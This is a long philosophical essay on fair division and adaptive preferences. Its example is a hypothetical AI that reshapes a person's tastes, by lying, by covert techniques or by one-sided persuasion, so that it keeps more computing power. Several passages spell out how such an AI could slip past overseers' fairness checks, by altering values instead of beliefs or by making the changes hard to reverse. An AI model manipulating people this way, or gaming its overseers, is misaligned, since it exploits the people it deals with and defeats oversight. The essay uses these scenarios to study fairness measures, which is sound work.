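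Covertness might supply the missing explanation in some of Enoch's cases, but not all. The woman who goes hungry may know exactly how her upbringing led her to this choice and believe that her parents raised her well. Nothing is hidden from her, and the wrong lies in her society's violation of her rights.

The two accounts agree about lies in the AI case. If someone lied to the young composer about her talent, and she turned to philosophy and let you take her instruments, Enoch thinks her consent might not have its full force, even if you weren't the liar. So an AI that lied to Ines about her simulations couldn't justify keeping 90 units by pointing out that she accepts it. Neither could an honest AI if some other company had told her the lies.

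They may disagree when the wrong is done openly. Suppose Ines already owned 40 units of computing power and the AI took 30 of them by force. She knows what happened and why, and she deliberately trains herself to care about her land instead. This is character planning and nothing about it is covert, but an injustice caused it.

Even then, Enoch requires the injustice to have shaped the preference in the appropriate way. He imagines a man whom a kidnapper holds for years in a room with a piano. The man comes to love playing it and still does after his release. The kidnapping was unjust and caused his love of the piano, but its injustice seems irrelevant, and the preference is his own. Enoch relies on intuition to tell such cases from those where the injustice matters. That is difficult in Ines's case, because she could come to put less weight on computing power either by growing to love the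 land, as the man loves the piano, or by giving up on something the AI took from her. Both changes produce the same ranking, which is all the envy test uses. If the AI took the units to make her lose interest in computing power, though, the injustice does matter, because it was meant to change her preference, whereas the kidnapping was not meant to change the man's.

On Enoch's account, people can also make a doubtful preference their own by endorsing it later. Ines might have to find out what the AI did, understand why it casts doubt on her preference, and still decide to keep it. Her motives for endorsing it must not have the same defect as the preference. This requirement answers the objection to plain endorsement, because approval that the AI had wrongfully produced wouldn't count. But someone then has to check how both her preference and her approval were formed.

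### When the fairness of the division is in question

To apply Enoch's proposal, we have to know what counts as an injustice. To avoid circularity, he says the injustice can't consist in the damage to autonomy that it is supposed to explain. But an earlier violation of someone's autonomy may still explain why her later preferences aren't fully her own.

Combining the proposal with the envy test creates another circle. Suppose the AI persuaded Ines openly and accurately, and that it wronged her only if it left her with less than a fair share. Whether her share is fair depends on the result of the envy test. That result depends on which ranking counts, which in turn depends on whether the AI wronged her.

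Assume first that her share is fair. Then the AI did her no injustice, so her current ranking counts. She envies nobody by that ranking, so the division passes, as we assumed. Now assume that her share is unfair. Then an injustice shaped her current ranking, so we use her earlier one instead. She envies the AI by that ranking, so the division fails, as we assumed. The proposal therefore confirms whichever assumption we start with and gives us no reason to choose one over the other.

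The circle disappears when the AI has done something wrong whatever the right division may be, such as lying or taking property Ines already owned. Enoch says that with clear injustices like these, we often don't need a complete theory of justice. Cutting off her computing power is harder to judge. If she owned it, the AI stole it, as Aesop stole the grapes. If it was part of what the two of them had yet to divide, whether she was entitled to it is exactly what they disagree about.

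One could also argue that an allocator has a duty not to influence the preferences on which it will base the division. Judges have to step aside from cases in which they have a financial interest, even if they would have decided them fairly. If allocators had this duty, persuading Ines would breach it however large a share she got, and Enoch's proposal would then cover open and accurate persuasion too. But the argument for the duty couldn't assume that her new preference isn't her own. It would also have to explain why an allocator should have less freedom to influence the other parties than Ronald Dworkin gave his bidders. The obvious answer is that no bidder in his auction decides who gets what.

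On Enoch's account, autonomy comes in degrees. A preference is less autonomous the more serious the injustice that shaped it and the larger the part that injustice played. He accepts that on a demanding theory of justice, many of our preferences are far from fully autonomous, but he regards this as a sad fact about politics, not a fault in his theory. The envy test, however, gives only a yes or a no. Anyone applying his account to Parr's restriction would have to decide how much injustice in a ranking's history disqualifies it.

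Disqualifying Ines's ranking wouldn't permit anyone to impose computing power on her. Enoch distinguishes autonomy as living by one's own deep commitments from autonomy as *sovereignty*, or having the last word on a matter. Ines keeps the last word on her own choices even when injustice has shaped what she wants. He thinks such injustice leaves less reason, or perhaps none, to protect her choices for the sake of autonomy in the first sense, but doesn't by itself justify interfering. The AI may no longer cite her acceptance in its defence, but she may still turn down a larger share.

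### What Ines would have wanted without the AI

If Ines's current ranking doesn't count, the envy test needs a substitute, such as the ranking she would have today if the AI had never influenced her. This is better than her earlier ranking, which may be out of date. She might have spent a summer on a farm since then and lost some of her interest in computing power without any influence from the AI. Authenticity can also be defined this way, so that her preferences are authentic to the extent that they match the ones she would have had without the AI.

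Let $a^*$ be the weight she would now put on computing power without the AI's influence. She has 10 units and 60 hectares, so the division passes if $a^*$ is at most about 0.156. If the summer on the farm alone would have lowered her weight from 0.5 to 0.3, she would still have envied the AI, so the division fails. If it would have lowered her weight to 0.1, the division passes, and the AI's persuasion made no difference. Enoch similarly thinks that a preference may still be autonomous if an injustice and something innocent would each have been enough to produce it.

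This definition covers lies, hidden techniques, cutting off her power and open persuasion, and nobody has to decide whether the AI wronged her. It has trouble when two AIs want the computing power and either could have persuaded her without the other. Each can truthfully say that she would have had the same ranking without it. To avoid this, we have to ask what she would have wanted without either AI's influence.

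A more serious objection is that the definition excludes too much. If the AI told Ines the truth about her simulations, the definition would still use the ranking she would have held in ignorance. The women in Andhra Pradesh would have gone on accepting dirty water if nobody had influenced them, and few people would call that their authentic preference. A preference free of one particular influence may still be bad, poorly informed, or shaped by worse influences.

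One could answer that the definition should exclude only the influence of parties who stand to gain. The government, which ran the consciousness-raising programme in Andhra Pradesh, wasn't competing with the women for their water. For Ines, we would then ask what she would want if an assistant with nothing to gain from the computing power had advised her for the same months. That assistant would presumably also have told her that her simulations repeated other people's work, so she would keep what she had learned. But it would have had no reason to leave out the fifty facts on the other side.

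Using the right ranking in the envy test doesn't undo every gain from influence. As in the equal-income market, a division can pass the test by that ranking too and still leave Ines worse off than she would have been under the uninfluenced division.

### Finding out what she would have wanted

Nobody can observe how Ines's life would have gone without the AI. A simulation can rerun the same user with different recommendations, so Carroll and colleagues could compare a recommender's effect on tastes with the drift that would have happened anyway. With real people, researchers have to compare groups, as in the experiments on political persuasion, which shows only the average effect.

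Suppose a trial finds that people who talked with the AI give computing power an average weight of 0.1, while otherwise similar people who never talked with it give it an average of 0.3. That would be good evidence that the AI lowers people's weights. But if weights in the second group ranged from 0.05 to 0.6, Ines's weight without the AI could have been above or below 0.156, so we couldn't say whether she would have envied the AI. A record of her preferences from before she met the AI would narrow the range. Overseers could also stop trying to judge each person separately and treat the trial as a reason to distrust this AI's influence on everybody.

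Even this requires a group of people whom AI hasn't influenced. If Ines learned to read from an AI tutor, her parents asked an AI how to bring her up, and her friends get most of their opinions from their own assistants, then there is no earlier ranking to go back to. A few communities might have refused to use AI, but they would differ from hers in many other ways, so we could learn little about her from what their members think of computing power. Without AI, she would have had other teachers and other interests, and might have grown up to be a programmer or a farmer. Even someone who knew everything about her might find no single ranking that she would have had.

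The same is true of parents and schools. No one knows what Ines would have wanted without any upbringing, and we normally accept her preferences as hers anyway. If growing up with AI is like growing up with schools, we shouldn't look for a ranking free of all AI influence. We could still ask how her preferences would differ if the AI that advised her had nothing to gain from them. Even if everyone used AI from birth, researchers could study this by giving some people an assistant from the party that wants the computing power and others an assistant with no stake in it.

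Such a trial would miss any influence that the two assistants shared. If the companies that train all the assistants would rather keep the computing power for themselves, even the supposedly neutral assistant may play down the value of that power. Both groups would then want less of it, and the trial would find no difference between them. People in the two groups also talk to one another, so the first assistant could influence people who had never used it, which would make its effect look smaller than it was.

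## Who should bear the cost of a taste that someone else produced

Even when nobody can establish what Ines would have wanted without the AI, we can still ask who should bear the loss caused by her new taste. With 10 units of computing power, she would once have needed 90 hectares to stop envying the AI, and now she accepts 60. Because her taste changed, the AI has 30 hectares that she would otherwise have. She would be glad to get them back, because she still prefers more land to less.

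Ines has acquired a *cheap taste*, which takes fewer resources to satisfy. Since Dworkin published his theory, philosophers have argued about the reverse case: whether a society that aims at equality should give more to people with *expensive tastes*, who need more resources than others to reach the same level of welfare, meaning either enjoyment or the satisfaction of preferences. People who bear the cost of an expensive taste end up with less welfare than others, whereas people who bear the cost of a cheap one end up with fewer resources and may not mind.

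### Louis, Paul and Fred

Dworkin's main example is Louis, who trains himself to need ancient claret and plovers' eggs to be as satisfied as other people. If the aim were equal welfare, everyone else would have to pay for his dinners. Dworkin's auction gives Louis as many tokens as anyone else, with no extra for his expensive tastes.

The political philosopher Cohen (1989), in *On the Currency of Egalitarian Justice*, also opposes compensating Louis for his taste for claret, but only because Louis chose to develop it. Cohen thinks equality is mainly about removing the effects of exploitation and *brute luck*, meaning luck that doesn't result from a risk the person could have avoided. He therefore asks whether someone could have avoided an expensive taste or could get rid of it now.

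The two views lead to different conclusions about Paul, who loves photography, and Fred, who loves fishing. Fred can easily afford fishing, but photography is too expensive for Paul. Paul hates fishing and could not have helped hating it. The envy test is satisfied, because Paul could afford to go fishing as readily as Fred can. Cohen thinks Paul should get help, perhaps through subsidised community leisure facilities.

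Dworkin replied that people are responsible for tastes they identify with, however they came to have them. If someone's taste reflects his convictions about how to live, it would be bizarre for him to demand compensation for the bad luck of finding Mozart more intriguing than hip-hop. As Clayton explains, Dworkin makes an exception for a man who can't bear tap water, sees no good reason for his dislike and wishes he could lose it. This taste gets in the way of the life he wants, so in principle others should help him pay for bottled water.

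The example of religious burdens gives Dworkin's view some support. Scanlon (1986), in *Equality of Resources and Equality of Welfare*, considers someone raised in a faith that makes heavy demands or causes a lot of guilt. Her burdens are partly a matter of luck, since she could have been raised in another faith. But it would be odd for her to claim compensation for them, because she accepts them for the sake of beliefs she thinks are right.

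Cohen answers that a person can identify with a taste and still regret its price. Someone who loves a kind of music that is hard to obtain is unlucky that it is expensive, but he needn't wish that he loved something else. Arneson, in *Equality and Equal Opportunity for Welfare*, makes a similar point about two poor tribes that receive a government subsidy. One uses peyote in its ceremonies and the other a drink made from a different cactus. If the price of peyote rises sharply, the first tribe can ask for a larger subsidy without disowning its religion.

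Identification is also the wrong test for people who seldom reflect. Dworkin would help someone with a craving she wishes she didn't have. Cohen points out that another person might suffer from the same craving without ever wishing either to keep it or to be rid of it, and that refusing to help her for that reason would be unfair.

### The pill test

One way to find out whether people identify with a taste is to offer them a pill that would change it. The man who can't bear tap water would take a pill that made him like it, but Paul would probably refuse one that made him love fishing.

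Suppose someone offers Ines a pill that would restore the weight she gives computing power to 0.5. She refuses, because she is happy with her land and the pill would bring back a desire that 10 units can't satisfy. By Dworkin's criterion, the taste is hers and she should bear the loss of 30 hectares. Dworkin can avoid this result by appealing to his principle of authenticity, but then her answer about the pill doesn't determine whether she should bear the loss.

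Under Cohen's criterion, Ines doesn't have to bear the loss, because she didn't choose the taste. He stresses that Louis had a choice and that no process circumvented his will. If the AI wore down Ines's interest in computing power with a technique she never noticed, it circumvented her will.

Her contentment doesn't cancel her claim either, because Cohen counts a lack of resources as a disadvantage in itself, as well as a lack of welfare. His example is Tiny Tim, the cheerful disabled boy in Dickens's *A Christmas Carol*. Egalitarians would want to give Tim a wheelchair before asking how happy he was, and learning that he was very happy wouldn't change their minds.

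The AI could still try to use the pill in its own defence. Cohen defines an involuntary disadvantage as one that doesn't appropriately reflect choices the person "has made or is making or would make". He also says that someone who could now overcome a disadvantage can ask for help overcoming it, but can't usually expect compensation instead. The AI might therefore offer Ines the pill for free and argue that if she turns it down, she has chosen to go without the 30 hectares.

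This argument would let a burglar hypnotise the owner of a painting into disliking it, offer to return it, and keep it when she declined. Ines refuses the pill because of the very preference that the AI gave her, so her refusal does not seem to appropriately reflect her own choice. Cohen regards the genuineness of a choice as a matter of degree, and says that the more relevant information people had, the less they can complain about the result. Ines's refusal may therefore carry more weight, and leave her less to complain about, if she knows how the AI changed her and how much land it gained.

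Cohen's treatment of Jude, a character Dworkin invented, is less favourable to Ines. Jude had very modest desires at first, but then he read Hemingway and wanted to watch bullfights. He now needs more money than he did, though still less than most people need to be equally satisfied. Cohen would let him have the money to travel to Spain, but thinks Jude could reasonably accept somewhat less than the normal income, because he is good at getting welfare out of resources. The AI has made Ines good at this too, so the same reasoning might justify giving her less than an equal share.

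But Jude's modest desires came from luck, while Ines's came from an AI that wants what she gives up. Cohen wants equality to remove the effects of exploitation as well as luck, so he has a reason to keep the AI from getting it. If Ines can manage on less and there is a case for taking something from her, whatever is taken should go to people such as Tomas, who had no part in changing her.

Dworkin's more general objection to relying on choice is that nobody ultimately chooses their tastes. Louis cultivated a love of claret because he had certain ideas about a good life, and he didn't choose those ideas. If people deserve compensation for whatever they didn't ultimately choose, Louis deserves it too, and everyone ends up with a claim to equal welfare. Cohen accepts that his view may depend on hard questions about free will, but says this is no reason to give it up.

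Ines's case is easier than Louis's in one respect. The AI decided what Ines would want, whereas nobody may have decided what Louis would think a good life is. Cohen says that if someone deliberately develops an expensive taste, it is nobody else's business to pay for it. By extension, a party that deliberately gives someone else a taste should bear the cost. We can apply this principle without deciding whether anyone is ultimately responsible for their tastes, as long as the AI had more control over Ines's taste than she did.

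### Equal opportunity for welfare

Arneson agrees with Cohen that people should bear the consequences of their own choices, but he measures advantage only by welfare. In the version he gave in a 1995 postscript, people have *equal opportunity for welfare* if they would all have the same expected lifetime welfare if each behaved, from the start of adulthood, as prudently as one could reasonably expect. Someone who gambles and loses, or who gives up her own comfort to save the whales, may end up with less welfare than others and have no complaint.

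Arneson defines a person's welfare as the satisfaction of the self-interested preferences she would have if she thought about them calmly, with full information and without mistakes. This protects Ines if the AI lied to her. If she had known that her simulations wouldn't run equally well on 10 units, she would have kept wanting more, so the ranking she had before the lie is closer to the one that determines her welfare.

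But Arneson makes an allowance for tastes that people can't shake off. Suppose a man would prefer poetry to cheap thrills if he could reshape his tastes without difficulty, but his love of cheap thrills is firmly fixed. A friend who only wants to improve his life should give him a bottle of jug wine for his birthday rather than a volume of Shelley. Arneson calls preferences that take this resistance into account *second-best*, and he uses them to measure people's opportunities. By this standard, Ines's cheap taste counts if the AI has made it permanent, but not if correcting the AI's lies would change her back. An AI that expected others to divide things this way would have a reason to make its changes hard to reverse.

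Equalising welfare also gives the AI a way to gain that the envy test doesn't. Suppose Ines and the AI are dividing 100 units of a single good. Ines needs $a$ units for each point of welfare and the AI needs $b$, and we can compare their points. If Ines gets $x$ units, their welfare is equal when

$$\frac{x}{a} = \frac{100 - x}{b}, \quad \text{so} \quad x = \frac{100a}{a+b}.$$

Suppose Ines and an AI divide 100 units of a good so that they have equal welfare. If each needs one unit per point of welfare, they get 50 units each. If the AI makes Ines so easy to please that she needs only a ninth of a unit per point, her share falls to 10. She still has as much welfare as the AI, so she has no complaint about unequal welfare, and Arneson's exception for choices makes no difference. But under the envy test, she would envy the AI's 90 units as long as she wanted more of the good.

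In a note, Arneson says that his proposal would seem to require an account of healthy preference formation that isn't itself based on preferences. In the postscript, he responds to the Tiny Tim example that a person can be wrong about her own good, so her actual desires and beliefs don't determine how much welfare she has. Either addition could restore Ines's claim, but only by bringing in a standard other than what she now wants.

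Scanlon objects more directly to treating preferences as a means to welfare. People want their preferences to stand up to reflection and the facts, but they don't think they have a reason to change a preference whenever doing so would bring more satisfaction. An AI therefore couldn't justify changing Ines's preferences by showing that she is now easier to satisfy. She might have welcomed an education that changed her mind, even if it left her harder to please.

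### Wanting to swap and judging oneself worse off

Dworkin's defenders can say that Paul isn't worse off than Fred. Clayton interprets Dworkin as using a *first-person test*, under which people can claim something as a disadvantage only if they regard it as one in their own lives. Paul wants enjoyment from photography in particular, so he wouldn't trade his love of photography for Fred's love of fishing, even if the trade would give him more enjoyment.

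Clayton supports this with the example of David and Michael, who both want to play football until Michael happens to develop a taste for cricket, which is more expensive. Michael's welfare falls, but he is delighted with the change and thinks his life is now more successful than David's. It would be strange to give him extra money for what he considers good luck.

But a person can prefer their own position to someone else's and still be worse off. Paul may be unwilling to give up photography because it is so much a part of him, and still think that Fred has the better life. Cohen describes Paul's life as a lot less pleasant than Fred's and perhaps less meaningful. Clayton considers the reply that Paul is disadvantaged in one respect, though not overall, and answers that some people with expensive tastes give no weight to welfare at all. That may be true, but it doesn't address people who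 care about welfare but care about something else more.

Parr separates these questions by distinguishing two readings of the envy test. On the first, a person is at a disadvantage only if she wants to swap positions with someone else. On the second, she is at a disadvantage only if she judges herself to be worse off. His example is a mother with a difficult child. She wouldn't swap her child for an easier one, but she may well think that parents of easier children are better off. She would then be at a disadvantage on the second reading but not the first. Michael has no complaint on either reading, since he is glad to have changed and thinks his life is going better than David's.

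The difference matters because the AI could make Ines refuse a swap without changing her view of what the bundles are worth. Suppose it leaves her weight on computing power at 0.5, but encourages her to name her fields and plant trees in memory of her grandmother. Parting with the land would now feel like a betrayal, so she refuses to exchange her bundle for the AI's, even though she admits that the AI got the better one. The AI has instilled an attachment to the land, whereas lowering her weight to 0.1 would change how she values the bundles.

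| What the AI has done | Does Ines want to swap? | Does she judge herself worse off? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Yes | Yes |
| Made her attached to her own land | No | Yes |
| Lowered her weight on computing power to 0.1 | No | No |

Overseers could look for an attachment by asking Ines which bundle she would recommend to a friend who owned neither. If only her attachment keeps her from swapping, she will recommend the AI's bundle. If she has come to care little about computing power, she may recommend her own bundle to anyone with similar interests. Overseers who use Parr's second reading would therefore detect an instilled attachment but miss an instilled change in what she values. An AI that knew they used it would do better to change what she values than to attach her to her bundle. The overseers could then rule out her verdict only by applying Parr's separate requirement that her judgement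 be authentic.

### AI systems built to want little

So far, Ines has had the implanted taste. Suppose instead that a company builds an AI that wants only a small supply of electricity, and people keep all the land and the rest of the electricity. The AI wouldn't swap its bundle for theirs, and it doesn't judge itself worse off, so the division is envy-free on both of Parr's readings.

Ines had an earlier ranking that a pill could restore, but a designed mind may have had no wants before its designers gave it some. We can't ask what it would have wanted without their influence, because it wouldn't exist without them. The AI can be treated unjustly only if it has interests that matter morally, and the following arguments assume that some future systems will have such interests.

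Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (2022), hold that if an AI is capable of informed consent, nobody should make it work without that consent. They add that consent isn't always enough to protect the AI's interests, especially if that consent was engineered. If customers want compliant workers, one unusually compliant AI could be copied to create an enormous exploited underclass whose members had all agreed to their conditions.

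Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza, in *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom* (2020), imagine a conscious probe designed to fly into the sun on a scientific mission and to be delighted at the prospect. They think something is wrong despite the probe's eagerness, because it doesn't value its own life as it should. They propose that if an AI deserves as much moral consideration as a human, its designers should give it a proper appreciation of its own worth and the freedom to explore other values.

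If an AI had seriously considered wanting more and still wanted little, we would have better grounds for accepting a small share on its behalf. But its designers also control how it explores alternatives. They could build it to consider many other ways of life and nearly always return to the one that suits them.

The philosopher Steve Petersen has defended building willing servants. He argues that a robot that truly wants to do the laundry gets what it wants by doing it, and that people didn't choose the desires that nature and upbringing gave them either. But Adam Bales argues in *Against Willing Servitude* (2025) that designing AI systems with moral status to be willing servants would violate their autonomy.

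An act can wrong someone who doesn't exist yet, which answers the objection to Bales that designers can't violate the autonomy of an AI they haven't yet made. If a couple planned to have a child and raise her to want nothing except to do their housework, we would object even though she had no earlier wants for them to suppress. Petersen's comparison with upbringing is also weaker when the designers benefit from what the AI wants, as this couple would.

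Still, part of our objection to the couple is that a child needs friends, play and an education, whether or not she has learned to want them. An AI built to want little may not need anything beyond what it wants. Cohen's criterion helps less here than it did for Ines because, although the AI didn't choose its cheap taste, we would also have to show that its small share is a disadvantage. Tiny Tim is disadvantaged, however cheerful he is, because he can't walk without help. It isn't clear that a small share would leave the AI unable to do anything that matters for its own sake.

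### AI systems built to want much

Designers could also make an AI extremely demanding. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2021) discusses digital minds with preferences that are very easy to satisfy and others with preferences much stronger than any human's. An AI gains nothing under the envy test by wanting the same things more intensely, but if the aim is equal welfare, it gets a larger share by needing more resources for each point of welfare. In the division of 100 units, if Ines needs one unit per point and the AI needs nine, she gets 10 units and the AI gets 90, the same split as when the AI made her nine times as easy to please.

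The exceptions that Cohen and Arneson make for choice don't prevent this, because the AI didn't choose its design. Like Paul, it has an expensive taste that it couldn't have avoided. Dworkin's criterion treats it like Louis. If the AI identifies with what it wants, it gets no more than an equal share, however frustrated that leaves it. Dworkin's criterion therefore protects people from an AI built to want too much but not from one that makes them want too little, while Cohen's view does the reverse.

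Charging whoever chose the taste would protect people in both cases. The AI that changed Ines would owe her the 30 hectares. A company that built a demanding AI would have to meet its demands out of the company's own share, and an AI that made itself more demanding would have to meet those demands out of its own share, as Louis does. But if the company has gone bankrupt, either the AI must be left frustrated through no fault of its own, or people who had no say in its design must give up resources. If companies could count on the public to meet these demands, they would also have less reason to avoid building such systems.

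In his remarks about therapy, Cohen argues that someone who has an expensive taste through no fault of his own should get treatment to remove it, if the treatment is inexpensive and inoffensive and he agrees to it. This suggests retraining the AI to want less, which might take far fewer resources than giving it 90 units. But an AI that identified with its wants might refuse. Retraining it anyway would mean implanting a cheap taste in an unwilling party so that others could keep more, which is what the AI did to Ines.

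## Measures of fairness that do not rely on the person's own ranking

An AI gains by implanting a taste that is easy to satisfy only if the division depends on what people want, so a measure of fairness that ignored wants would remove its motive to do so. The political theorist Álvaro de Vita is among those who look for a non-subjective way to compare how well people live. He rejects the economist John Harsanyi's *principle of preference autonomy*, the view that a person's own wants are the ultimate test of what is good for her.

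### Primary goods

The political philosopher John Rawls compared people by their shares of *primary goods*. These are basic rights and liberties, opportunities, positions of responsibility, income and wealth, and the social bases of self-respect. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971) he described them as things a rational person wants whatever else she wants, and he later described them as what free and equal citizens need. He thought inequalities in income and wealth were just only if they benefited the people who had least.

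This measure does not count contentment. If an AI persuades Ines to be happy with a tenth of the computing power, her wealth does not grow. Self-respect counts only through its social bases, such as equal standing in law, which an outsider can check without asking how anyone feels.

The AI may still influence the result of an index of primary goods through the index's weights. Computing power and land both count as wealth, so comparing Ines's (10, 90) with the AI's (90, 10) requires valuing a hectare relative to a unit of computing power. Market prices could provide that value, but they depend on what people want. In the equal-income market where the AI had lowered Ines's weight on computing power to 0.1, each good cost one token, so the two bundles appear equal at 100 tokens each. At the prices of the uninfluenced division, 1.4 tokens a unit and 0.6 tokens a hectare, her bundle is worth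 68 tokens and the AI's is worth 132. The index is therefore protected from the AI's influence only if its weights come from a source the AI can't influence.

Sen objected to Rawls's index of primary goods because the same goods do less for some people than for others. Someone who can't walk may need a larger income than her neighbour to get around equally well, but if their incomes are the same, the index shows no difference between them. This is one reason Sen and Nussbaum look at what people can do with their goods.

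### Capabilities and flourishing

Nussbaum lists ten central capabilities, including bodily health, play, practical reason and control over one's environment, and wants every society to bring every person up to a minimum level of each. A surplus of one doesn't make up for a shortfall in another. Capabilities are measured by what a person could do if she chose, so a woman whose village has no clean water has a shortfall in bodily health even if she is content.

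An AI could also get round a capability threshold by persuading Ines not to use an option, since the threshold requires only that the option be open to her. Suppose a free clinic near her home uses electricity that the AI wants. If the AI talks her out of going, she still has the capability to be healthy, and her illness looks like her own choice. Nussbaum could reply that the AI has damaged another capability on the list, practical reason, which includes being able to reflect critically on how to live. That reply is convincing if the AI drugged or deceived Ines. But if it gave her an accurate but one-sided account of the clinic, we have to ask how she formed her preference, which the list was supposed to let us avoid.

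Khader also appeals to flourishing, but she uses it to decide when a preference deserves a closer look. In *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011) she proposes a deliberately vague and minimal conception of flourishing that people from many cultures could accept. If someone's preference conflicts with it, an aid worker has grounds for suspicion and should then work out with that person what, if anything, to change. Contentment doesn't remove the suspicion, because going hungry conflicts with basic flourishing even if the person doesn't mind it. But contentment can affect the conversation that follows, since Ines may sincerely tell the aid worker that she needs nothing.

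Khader's account has the same limit as Nussbaum's list, since by either standard nothing is wrong as long as Ines can live well on her reduced share. Rawls's index is more demanding here because it compares shares at every level.

### Parr's three objections

Parr gives three objections to measures that can class someone as disadvantaged even when she disagrees. Using them usurps a judgement about her life that is hers to make. It disrespects her by treating her view of her own good as something others may set aside. It may also burden other people for her sake when she thinks they are worse off than she is.

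The last of these could happen in Ines's case. She gives computing power a weight of only 0.1, so she ranks her own bundle of (10, 60) above the AI's (90, 40) and thinks the AI is worse off. An official who counted a unit of computing power and a hectare as equal wealth would value her bundle at 70 and the AI's at 130, and would take from the AI to give to her.

The AI is in a poor position to complain about that burden, since it produced the belief that it is worse off. Tomas is in a better position because, whatever we think of Ines's judgement, he didn't tamper with it. If the official takes the extra computing power from him, and Ines thinks he is worse off too, Parr's objection is as strong as it would be if nobody had influenced Ines.

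The charge of usurpation is much weaker if the AI lied to Ines or used a technique she never noticed, because the AI had already taken the judgement away from her. The charge still has some force, because an official who replaces the AI's verdict with one from a list does not restore her own judgement. Telling her what the AI did and asking her again would usurp less, though her answer might still reflect the AI's influence. If the AI instead convinced her with open and accurate arguments, the judgement is hers and the objection applies in full, even though the AI gained.

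The charge of disrespect is the hardest of the three to dismiss. Hearing that a machine planted your values may be more insulting than hearing that you have misjudged your situation. Much depends on whom the official is addressing. Telling the AI that it may not rely on Ines's acceptance doesn't insult her, just as voiding a contract doesn't insult the victim of a fraud. But telling Ines that she doesn't know what is good for her may well insult her. A rule that gives everybody the same claim to primary goods avoids singling her out, and she can still turn down whatever she doesn't want.

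### Mistakes that the envy test inherits

Critics of the envy test complain that it relies too heavily on people's own judgements and so is wrong when they are. Parr considers a deaf man who does not regard deafness as a disadvantage and a smoker who thinks the same of smoking. If neither thinks he is worse off than other people, then by the envy test neither is disadvantaged, even if both are wrong.

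In response, Parr distinguishes mistakes in forming values from mistakes in pursuing them. If the smoker wants a long life and doesn't know that cigarettes will shorten it, he is wrong about how to get what he values. Someone can correct him by his own standards, and he would presumably be grateful. The deaf man may know all about hearing, belong to a community that uses sign language, and see nothing in his life that sound would improve. To call him mistaken, a critic has to claim that hearing is valuable whatever he cares about, which is much closer to the usurpation Parr objects to.

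An envy test that corrected mistakes in pursuit would catch some of what an AI might do. Let Ines keep her original weight of 0.5, and let the AI tell her falsely that her simulations can't make use of more than 10 units of computing power. She now thinks that the AI's bundle would be worth no more to her than 10 units and 40 hectares, so she compares

$$\sqrt{10 \times 60} \approx 24.5 \quad \text{with} \quad \sqrt{10 \times 40} = 20$$

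and envies nobody. With the facts corrected, the AI's bundle is worth $\sqrt{90 \times 40} = 60$ to her, and the division fails.

Correcting factual errors doesn't help if the AI has changed what Ines values. If she has come to find simulations pointless, she isn't mistaken about how to get what she wants. An AI that expected overseers to correct factual errors would therefore do better to change her values. But a change in values isn't always clearly distinct from a factual error. Ines may value simulations less because she believes that nobody reads the results, and if that belief is false, correcting it might restore both her interest in simulations and her envy.

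### Two sceptics about adaptation

The philosopher Dale Dorsey disputes the assumption made so far that adaptation is a reason to distrust a preference. He calls adaptive preferences a red herring, arguing that a person's adaptation does not help explain what is wrong with her preference. A footballer whose career ends through injury might come to love coaching more than she ever loved playing. She has adapted, but hardly anybody would see a fault in her new preference. If we do see a fault in a woman's preference for putting up with abuse, something other than adaptation must explain it, perhaps the harm she suffers or a conflict with other things she values.

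Dorsey's argument means that overseers can't discount Ines's ranking merely because it fits what she has. This is a reason to prefer measures of what people have or can do, which don't require anyone to identify adaptation. The argument doesn't excuse an AI that lies to Ines, since the lie is a separate fault.

Donald Bruckner, another philosopher, goes further and defends some adaptive preferences as fully rational and worth pursuing. He distinguishes these from the fox's sour grapes by whether the person endorses the preference, but the AI might produce the endorsement as well. Bruckner's main concern, however, is what a person has reason to pursue, whereas the envy test uses preferences to judge whether a division is fair. Ines may have excellent reasons to spend her days farming, given what she now loves, but the AI has no right to cite that love in defence of its 90 units. One can therefore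 agree with Bruckner about how Ines should live and still refuse to let her ranking settle the division.

### What disabled people report

Disabled people often rate their lives more highly than outsiders expect. They may have resigned themselves to less, or they may know what their lives are like when outsiders don't. The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes has argued that people who dismiss such testimony as adaptive usually do so because they already assume that disability is bad. If so, they can't support that assumption by calling the testimony adaptive.

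This is a serious difficulty for every measure described so far, because protecting a measure from the effects of contentment also prevents people's testimony from changing it. Nussbaum's list includes being able to use the senses. Read literally, it places the deaf man below a threshold however well he argues that he lacks nothing. A defender can answer that society owes him only the option of hearing, through surgery or a device, and that he may decline it. That answer spares him unwanted treatment, but it still classes his life as deficient, and it may direct money to surgery when he would rather have it spent on interpreters.

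Taking all contentment at face value would also be a mistake, because it would count Jayamma's acceptance in favour of the kiln's wages. The deaf man's testimony is better evidence than Ines's because many deaf people who have never met report much the same thing, some of them have experienced both hearing and deafness, and nobody set out to make them say it to keep something for himself. None of these reasons depends on how content he or Ines is. Overseers could look for similar support for Ines's testimony by asking people who have lived with 10 units of computing power and had no contact with the AI.

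### Undominated diversity

Economists who measure freedom have also tried to look beyond a person's own ranking. They rank sets of options by how much freedom each gives a person, and some have used her preferences to do it. *Adaptive preferences, self-expression and preference-based freedom rankings* describes a problem that Berlin had already raised with this approach, which is that adapting your preferences to your constraints doesn't make you freer. Several economists have therefore proposed using the preferences that it would be reasonable for a person to hold. If a weight of 0.5 on computing power is reasonable, Ines's lack of computing power limits her freedom even when her own weight is 0.1. But somebody has to decide which preferences are reasonable, and critics find this no less problematic than using her actual ones.

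The Belgian philosopher Philippe Van Parijs avoids that decision by consulting the preferences that people in the society really have. Van Parijs (1990), in *Equal Endowments as Undominated Diversity*, generalises an idea that Bruce Ackerman had applied to genetic differences. A person's endowment includes her talents and disabilities as well as her external resources. One endowment *dominates* another if everybody prefers it, and *undominated diversity* requires that no endowment dominate another. Writing $E_i$ for party $i$'s endowment, the condition is

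$$\text{for all } i \text{ and } j, \text{ there is some } k \text{ such that } E_i \succeq_k E_j.$$

Van Parijs describes this as a condition of potential freedom from envy. The person with the smaller endowment may envy someone, as long as at least one member of the society would not if they were in her place.

Undominated diversity consults everybody's rankings, but this does not protect a single manipulated person, because her own altered ranking can end her claim to more. As Olson (2020) points out in *The Solidarity Solution*, redistribution has to stop once at least one individual ranks the previously dominated bundle as high as the other. In an example limited to Ines's bundle of (10, 60) and the AI's bundle of (90, 40), the AI's bundle dominates hers if everybody gives computing power a weight of 0.5, so she has a claim to more. If the AI lowers her weight to 0.1, she becomes the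 one person who prefers her own bundle, and her claim ends even if a million others still prefer the AI's.

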